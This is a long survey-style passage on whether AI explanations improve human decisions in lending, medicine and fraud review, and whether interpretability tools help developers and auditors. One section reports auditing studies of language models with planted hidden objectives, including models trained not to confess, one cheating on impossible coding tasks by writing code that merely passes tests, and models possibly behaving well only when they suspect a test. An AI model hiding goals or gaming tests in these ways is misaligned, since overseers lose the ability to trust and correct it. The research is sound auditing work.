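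With the explanation, the officer agrees with the model 80 times instead of 70 but still makes 75 correct decisions, because the five extra errors cancel out the five extra successes.

Accuracy can also rise when judgement hasn't improved. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − w),

where p is the share of advice that is right, h the share of right advice the officer follows, and w the share of wrong advice the officer follows. If an explanation just makes the officer more compliant, h and w both rise by some amount d, and accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d. With p at 75% and d at 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by five points, although the officer is no better at spotting bad advice. A study that reports only accuracy can't tell this apart from a real improvement in judgement.

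This is close to what happened in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. A language model gave each participant a verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a short written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw both:

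| Shown with the overall verdict | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Written explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The written explanations significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement came from people agreeing with the model more often. Someone who had always followed the advice would have scored 75%, better than any of the groups.

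Seeing the separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the advice only when the verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants still had good reason to find agreement reassuring, since two sources that agree are usually better evidence than two that conflict. People who saw the verdicts conflict did not change their decisions, which is more worrying because a conflict in a real system may well be a warning.

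### The average effect of an explanation

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. Neither giving an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

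Who was better at the task mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. One research team tested this on two tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore advice.

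They conclude that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they compared results across very different tasks and had too few studies to test whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others.

A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), isolates the effect of explanations better by comparing people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who saw the same kind of prediction and an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, an effect of that size would be about one percentage point.

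Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting:

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05, not significant |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The result did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and sets of similar examples. A designer who changes only the type of explanation therefore shouldn't expect much improvement.

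Both meta-analyses mostly cover people who were new to the system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice, and were not told whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. A loan officer who uses the same display for years might learn which explanations go with bad scores, but slowly, because a loan can take years to default.

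### Fraud analysts and clinicians

Professionals might use explanations better than the public does, but few studies of reliance include professionals. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) had fraud analysts judge real online transactions. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also a model's score, and then also a feature attribution. They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and each of the three attribution methods tested recovered only part of that loss. Without the data-only stage, the explanations would have looked successful.

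Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) revised this experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, removing simplifications that had made the task unlike the analysts' real work. They found no evidence that the explanations helped. Both studies used explanations built from the same sort of input contributions, so the benefit in the first may have depended on its artificial set-up.

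Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In the study, 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw which regions of the X-ray had influenced those predictions. For some patients, the predictions came from a model that was systematically biased, for example by age.

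| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, prediction and highlighted regions | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and highlighted regions | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, which was not statistically significant. Highlighting is a coarse form of explanation for this purpose because it shows a clinician which region of an X-ray influenced the model's output but not what the model inferred from it. A clinician busy with a sick patient may not stop to question why the model relied on the wrong region.

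Reviews of clinical research are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no significant change. In one of the 23, the share of correct neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included highlighted images.

However, most of the 34 studies compared clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's output, or measured how far they agreed with it, so many of the gains could come from the prediction rather than the explanation. In Haag's figures, AI help with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over the prediction alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that separates the effects of the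 prediction and the explanation by revealing them in stages.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, reports a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations made the clinicians better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But the review also lists this study among three in which over-reliance or similar biases sometimes appeared, so the overall improvement does not show that the explanations were harmless.

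Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. In a study described in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians rated sepsis treatment advice as more useful when it came with feature explanations. According to a review summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, explanations can raise clinicians' trust when they are concise and clinically relevant, and can lower it when they are confusing or take too much effort. This helps in choosing the level of detail, but a clinician who trusts a biased model more will make worse decisions.

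### Loans, exam results and chatbot answers

Two recent experiments put lay people in the loan officer's position. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications, each described by 11 facts. One group had no AI and another saw its prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all this and one kind of explanation:

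| Explanation | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Examples | The three most similar past applications, with differences highlighted |
| Feature attribution | A bar for each of the 11 facts |
| Rule | One if-then rule, with figures for how reliable and how widely applicable it was |
| Counterfactual | Three altered versions of the application, with the changes highlighted |

None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy at the threshold the researchers set in advance. The AI's confidence had a clearer effect, because people followed its advice more when it was confident. This was risky, since the confident advice was right on only two of four loans, while the less confident advice was right on three of four. The screen also showed an overall accuracy of 83%, which was correct for the model's test data but misleading here, because the AI was right on only five of the eight loans.

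Unplanned tests suggested that counterfactuals might have helped after all. Together, the accuracy and agreement estimates seem to imply that the benefit came mainly when the AI was wrong. However, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions.

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, also reported a benefit from counterfactuals. The study is in predictive process monitoring, which uses records of a business process to predict how a case will end. The 179 participants decided on four loan applications, before and after seeing an explanation. The AI was right about two of them and wrong about two. Counterfactuals raised the average number of correct decisions by 0.31 out of four, while rules and feature attributions made no significant difference. Everyone saw advice from the same model,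 but the gain was 0.45 among those told it was 63% accurate and 0.15 among those told it was 96% accurate.

This result is weaker than it looks. The study had no group without explanations, so some people may have improved just by thinking again. At least one of the published averages must also be wrong. For the group that improved most, the averages after the explanation were 3.48 agreements with the AI and 2.84 correct decisions across four loans, which add up to 6.32. The total can't exceed six, because the AI was right on only two of the loans, and when it was wrong a participant could either agree with it or be correct, but not both.

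Participants were most satisfied with the rules and found them easiest to understand, even though the rules didn't improve their decisions.

Language models can easily replace such displays with a paragraph of prose. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested prose explanations on 320 people. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. They saw a table of facts and the AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

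No version of the explanation significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive explanations made people much slower and increased agreement less, perhaps because the exaggerated language put readers off. The AI was right roughly 70% of the time, so a general rise in agreement should have raised accuracy slightly. An exploratory analysis suggests that it did not because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

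Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with chatbots in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. When the model gave supporting details for its answer, people relied on it more, whether or not the answer was correct. But they relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent.

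### Why explanations often add so little

Sometimes an explanation contains nothing the person has missed, as Guo and colleagues found for most explanations in the experiment on beer and book reviews. Similarly, participants using the lending displays could already see the applicant's income and credit history. The attributions showed how much weight the model gave each one, but not whether that weight was right.

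Another reason is that checking advice takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain. In a simplified version of the argument, checking is worthwhile when

cost of checking < chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake.

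Suppose the lender's model is wrong on 20% of applications, a check reveals half of its errors, and a mistake costs $500. Checking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $500 = $50 per application on average. If a check takes an hour of the officer's time, at $60, the officer should follow the score without checking. An explanation that cut the check to ten minutes, or $10, would make it worthwhile. A longer explanation that the officer had to read on top of the full file would make checking cost even more. If the model improved and was wrong on only 5% of applications, checking would be worth $12.50, so officers might sensibly check a better model less often.

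Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money people could earn. Likewise, a loan officer has little reason to spend an hour preventing a bad loan that costs the lender $500 but costs the officer nothing.

People may spend little time reading an explanation before they decide whether to follow a model's advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict which of 15 university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. They spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. To check who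 was reading, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. However, the AI had just confirmed their correct first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Participants who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer.

The third problem is that an explanation may be just as convincing when the advice is wrong. Spillner and colleagues presented the same kind of information as highlighting, a bar chart or text. When the AI disagreed with them and gave a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to its answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% if it was wrong. The text persuaded them but barely helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience did better with text, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

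These figures come from an exploratory analysis of 283 people, and the formats are not strictly comparable. The researchers chose the AI's suggestions by hand for the groups with highlighting or no explanation, but took them from a trained model for the groups with text or a chart. The comparison between right and wrong advice within the text group doesn't have this problem.

A language model asked to justify a prediction will usually produce an argument for it, whether or not the prediction is correct. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to accept long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low, and hypothesizes that this would reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. This might help an officer who dismisses good scores, but it would be the wrong remedy for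 one who already accepts nearly all of them.

### What the successful explanations had in common

The explanations that most clearly helped people were those that looked different when the advice was wrong. If a chatbot answers that the Rhine is longer than the Danube, and then gives their lengths as 1,230 and 2,850 kilometres, a reader can see the mistake without knowing any geography. Mishra and colleagues single out the finding on such inconsistencies as an exception to the usual pattern, in which disagreement makes people more sceptical of both good and bad advice. A path drawn through a maze also lets people see when the advice is wrong.

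A faulty explanation can also lead people to the right answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied lay people reading radiology reports. In some tasks, the readers' judgement and the AI's prediction were both wrong, but readers moved to the correct answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider the report instead of defending either answer.

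In these cases, users could also notice the warning with less effort than redoing the whole task would take. Sources meet this condition only in part, because a link is easy to see but someone has to open it to learn whether it supports the answer. Spillner and colleagues remark, from their own experience with chatbots, that people often consider whether a source is present and not what it says. People could therefore trust a chatbot more than they should when it cites irrelevant pages.

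Even when nobody can verify a model's answer, weaker clues can help a person judge whether to trust it. For example, a loan officer who sees that an applicant's records are a month old has reason to trust the model's score less for that applicant. A bar chart showing that debts lowered the score would look the same whether the record of those debts was correct or out of date.

The lender could also use the officer's first opinion to decide how much explanation to show. If the officer records a provisional decision before seeing the score, the display can stay brief when the two agree and give the reasons for any conflict when they don't. The drawback is that officers may stick with a wrong first decision. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who had thought longer about their first choice were less likely to change it, and participants overall rejected the AI's correct advice about half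 the time when it contradicted them. Experiments have also found that making people think before they see advice reduces over-reliance, but that people like it less.

Mishra and colleagues recommend something similar for systems that combine several sources. They would show the separate verdicts only when these conflict, explain the conflict, and state how it affects the system's reliability. For the loan officer, "the bank statements and the credit report show different debts for this applicant, and the score is wrong more often in such cases" would be better than two paragraphs, each arguing for one source. The lender would first have to check in its own records that the score is wrong more often in such cases.

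## Helping developers and auditors find and fix faults

A loan officer who distrusts a score can overrule it. A developer has to find out why the model produced that score and then change the model without making its other decisions worse. An auditor has to approve the model, reject it or demand a change. An explanation that shows only a symptom is too coarse for the developer or the auditor. Both need to know where the fault arises and what caused it, and both need an intervention whose effect they can check.

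How useful an explanation is also depends on the kind of fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested feature attributions on four kinds: a misleading cue in the training data, training examples with wrong labels, a network with reset weights, and inputs unlike the training data. There is little reason to expect one explanation to work equally well for wrong labels and misleading cues, a question the paper raises. A picture of which pixels mattered can expose a misleading cue, but no picture of the input will show a wrong label, because the label is in the training records.

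### One fault and three explanations

Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One hospital treats the sickest patients, and its scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image, so the model learns to treat the mark as a sign of pneumonia. The model does well on test images from the same hospitals. Then a clinic with mostly healthy patients buys the same scanner, and the model starts raising false alarms. The developer hears about them and has to trace them to the mark.

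A heatmap of one false alarm would shade the corner of the image. This shows her where to look, and she can easily test the mark's effect by covering it and running the model again. If the predicted chance of pneumonia drops from 80% to 20%, the mark caused the false alarm. She still doesn't know how the model came to rely on the mark, so she can't tell whether more training data would fix the problem or make it worse.

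A list of influential training examples could point to the cause. Methods that produce these lists estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, and hers would be full of pneumonia cases from one hospital. She could crop those images, or add healthy patients from the same scanner, and retrain. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics project that found harmful training demonstrations this way and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data. But the X-rays on her list also all come from one hospital and from very sick patients, so she would have to spot the mark herself.

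A labelled internal feature, such as "scanner mark", would show her where the network represents the mark. She could suppress it the same afternoon, without retraining the network. But the label may be wrong, or the feature may have split in two, in which case the second could respond to fainter marks and still cause false alarms after she suppresses the first.

| Explanation | What it locates | What she can change | How she can check the change |
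|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A region of the image | Cover or crop the region | Run the same images again |
| Influential training examples | Records that taught the model the link | The training data | Retrain and test on the clinic's images |
| Labelled internal feature | A direction in the network's activity | Suppress the feature | Compare outputs with and without it |

### Whether people notice the fault

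The heatmap helps only if the developer investigates the shaded corner. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concludes that explanations of finished models often help to confirm a misleading cue that someone already suspected, but seem less effective at revealing one that nobody expected. A developer who has heard about the new scanner will check the corner, but one who hasn't may dismiss it as noise. The developer would do better to list possible misleading cues first, such as the hospital, the scanner and the date, and then test the model on images that differ in only one of them.

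Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether lay people could pick the better of two models, a task that resembles an auditor's choice to approve or reject a model. Each of 796 participants compared ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the second was less accurate in New York. Participants saw a bar chart of how much each feature counted in each model, except for a control group, who saw bars of random length.

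| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 8 more features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Weights of a lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Ridge and lasso are both forms of linear regression, the type of model behind the child welfare scores. With the larger set of features, people who saw the ridge model's true weights did 13.5 points worse than people who saw random bars. Those who saw random bars may have done well because the screen also displayed each model's error, and picking the model with the smaller error would have been right six times in ten. The number of features in the chart made no detectable difference.

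SHAP helped most, but it beat random bars by only about seven points overall. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because the ridge and lasso charts described those simple models, while the SHAP charts described a separate black-box model. The participants were novices, and an engineer who knew both cities might have recognised the Los Angeles model more easily.

### Testing a repair

Finding the fault is half the job. Suppose the developer of the X-ray model suppresses the "scanner mark" feature and gets these results:

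| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, healthy patients with the mark | 40% | 12% |
| False alarms, healthy patients without a mark | 10% | 10% |
| Pneumonia detected, patients without a mark | 85% | 84% |
| False alarms, healthy patients with another scanner's mark | 38% | 37% |

The first row shows that the repair worked on the original fault. The second and third rows test its specificity, because the repair would be useless if it also made the model miss pneumonia. Orgad and colleagues add a second test of specificity, which is whether the component explains the fault better than the alternatives do. She could check this by suppressing several other features in turn and confirming that the false alarms stay at about 40%.

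The repair fails the generalization test in the last row. She has removed one mark, but the model still treats other scanners' marks as signs of disease. Orgad and colleagues would also want to know whether the finding holds when someone retrains the model from a different random start or builds a larger one.

She should also try the obvious alternative, blacking out the corners of every image. If that works just as well, she didn't need the internal feature. Orgad and colleagues criticize researchers for often comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They want comparisons with ordinary methods, which for a language model means prompting (giving it written instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further).

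### What happened when simple methods competed

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model. The main task was steering, which here meant getting the model to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points, which the researchers combined as

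score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

Under this formula, failing on any one point lowers the whole score. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one that praises the bridge but ignores the instruction scores 0. A second task was to detect whether a text contained the concept, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
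|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

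Choosing the autoencoder features with labelled examples made them much better at detecting concepts but didn't improve steering. Even as detectors, they were barely better than counting words. A feature that reliably detects a concept can therefore be a poor place to intervene. The developer of the X-ray model can't assume that a feature that detects scanner marks well is also the right one to suppress.

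LoReFT, the runner-up, learns small changes to the model's internal activity. Orgad and colleagues credit interpretability findings with inspiring this kind of fine-tuning. Interpretability research therefore contributed to a useful tool, but its users don't need to read an explanation.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that bad labels had limited how well the autoencoder features performed. They relabelled features by matching them with the tags that people put on posts in Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and kept only the best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Prompting scores also rose, possibly because the new labels were simpler, so better feature labels may not account for the whole gain. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and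 see its main use in research.

Other ways of changing internal activity have since done better than prompting on some tests. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which imitates a prompt's effect on the model's activity, beat prompting on two parts of AxBench. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting remained strongest on AxBench, but the new method did better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models. Neither result shows that developers benefit from reading labelled features. AxBench also measures how well a method adds a topic, whereas a developer with a faulty model usually wants to remove something.

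### Audits of models with a planted secret

An auditor often doesn't know what fault to look for. To test which tools help, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a language model and ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise with four teams that had different access to the model. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Three teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The auditors' tools included sparse autoencoder features and several other techniques, so their success doesn't show how much the features contributed.

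The AI company Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which are language models that plan and use tools on their own. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one run, interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to solving the puzzle. It had also used this puzzle while developing the agents, so the success rates may be too optimistic.

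Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor was again an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses per audit. It audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
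| Chat, and many machine-written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many machine-written set-ups in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many machine-written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work on the model's text alone. The five tools that use internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with tougher training against confessing. Honesty steering did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

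Sparse autoencoder features helped little overall, but they made a large difference for one model, which was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features related to AI governance, though two of the text-based tools reached 15. No internal tool helped with a model that gave special praise to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had that model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

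Some of the failures were due to how the agent used its tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. One of its active features was for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The language model in the simulated toxicity audit also missed some of the information in its features. A human auditor might have followed the clue, so these results are weak evidence about what people could do with the same tools.

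Tests with planted behaviours may also make internal tools look better than they are. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Internal tools still exposed the habit far more easily after some training methods than after others. It was often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's normal training, which is closer to how real faults arise. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

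### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 explained a short program and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the program's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. The researchers could therefore establish, without looking inside the model, that the misleading names had caused the error.

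The researchers collected many such experiments and used them to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, including a sparse autoencoder. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma 3, no tool improved the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone. The differences ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 on the scale AxBench uses for detection, and none was distinguishable from zero. Members of the team had helped build two of the three tools, so they had little reason to make those two look bad.

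The tools' output usually mentioned both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. For one tool, the researchers found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent had plenty of fine detail about what was active in the model but had to guess what caused what.

This test leaves out the most promising use of an internal feature, suppressing it to see what happens. The researchers banned interventions because the agent could have used them to run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against reading features, but little evidence either way about the kind of repair the X-ray developer tried.

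Some researchers argue that internal tools are better at suggesting causes than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian, and an internal tool helped trace this to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The researchers described each behaviour to two older language models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. That undermines the claim that the tools found causes nobody would have thought of. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, and an auditor with five guesses still has to work out which one is right.

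### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests they ran before release. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to study questions with no known answer, such as whether the model recognised a test without saying so or was thinking about how it would be graded. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave worse in use. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

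A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is the best candidate for something that internal explanations can reveal and other evidence can't. The model's answers may look the same whether or not it suspects a test, and its training data can't show what it noticed in one conversation. But nobody can directly check what the tools report about such suspicions. Where researchers did know the answer, internal tools sometimes worked better than ordinary chat, but better prompting found more, and searching the training data was also key to the puzzle that Anthropic's agents solved. Fine-grained internal explanations have therefore not yet clearly given auditors a finding that they could confirm and could not have reached by other means.

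Auditors can still use internal features as leads. If a model behaves worse when they suppress features for "this is a test", and no worse when they suppress unrelated ones, they have good reason to think its internal representation of being tested was affecting the results. Clearing a model because no worrying feature was active would be much riskier, since the agents in AuditBench often missed behaviours known to be present, even with the same kind of tool.

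## Checking an explanation and testing it with users

A lender that has written an explanation must check whether it is true of the model and whether it improves what people do. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend checking the explanation against the model before any user study. This avoids testing a false explanation on people. It also matters because a user study can't show whether an explanation is false. In the hotel review experiment, people's accuracy rose even when the highlighted words were random.

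### Whether it is true of the model

The usual check is to change the factors an explanation lists and run the model again. Stumpf and colleagues suggest checking whether the explanation is comprehensive and sufficient. If it is comprehensive, removing all the factors it lists should change the output. If it is sufficient, those factors alone should be enough to produce the output.

The scoring rule used earlier to work out recourse gave the refused applicant 2.5 points when she needed 4. Suppose her letter cites only her three years of credit history. To remove that reason, the lender replaces her three years with the average applicant's eight. This adds 2.5 points, enough for approval, so the letter passes the first check. To keep only that reason, the lender leaves her history alone and replaces her income and number of debts with the average values. This adds 3.5 points and also gets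 her the loan, so the letter fails the second check. Replacing any one of her three values with the average would get her approved, so only a letter that cites all three passes both checks.

Testing an explanation by removing part of an image or text is harder. A black square over part of an X-ray may change the output only because the model's training images had no black squares. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts, within a set tolerance, the effects of changes the model was trained to handle.

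A check is also useless if every explanation passes it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises this problem for tools that describe a network's internal activity in words, since a plausible description can fit almost any behaviour. It cites a 2018 test in which researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers and generated the explanations again. If an explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned.

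According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), tests of explanations rest on different assumptions, their results can vary between tasks and models, and nobody has established which to trust. It makes sense to choose the test closest to the action the user would take. If the letter advises the applicant to close a debt, the lender should remove that debt from her record and run the model again.

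The explanation should also be stable, meaning that similar cases with the same output get similar explanations. To test this, the lender could raise the applicant's income by $100 and generate the letter again. If the model still refuses her but the main reason switches from debts to credit history, a loan officer can't rely on either letter. Even when the method is sound, a tiny change can reverse the order of two inputs that count almost equally, and the letter should then present them as equally important. Some methods use random samples, so the lender should also run them several times on the same case.

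### When attribution methods disagree

Two methods can each be stable and still give different reasons for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that this happens often and that practitioners have no established way to resolve it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

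Much of it comes from choices that users never see. One is the choice of reference person, which reversed the order of the applicant's reasons in an earlier example. Another is how a method treats an input as missing. Suppose applicants with short credit histories also tend to have low incomes. To estimate how much the applicant's income contributed, a method can replace it with incomes drawn from all applicants, or only from those with histories as short as hers. Her $40,000 income will probably count less against her if the method uses only applicants with short histories, because they earn less.

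Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which attribution method is correct, because each answers a different question. They want researchers to report the choices behind every attribution. For a lender, this means choosing a method based on what the reader needs to know, before seeing the results. Otherwise, the lender could try several methods and send whichever reasons look least embarrassing. Averaging the methods' results wouldn't answer any reader's question.

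### Whether language models give their real reasons

A language model's fluent explanation of its own answer may leave out what drove that answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a direct test. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and gives an answer. The researchers then add one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

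*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour. Explanations from every model tested raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations therefore contain real information, but even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Very weak models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models were not consistently better.

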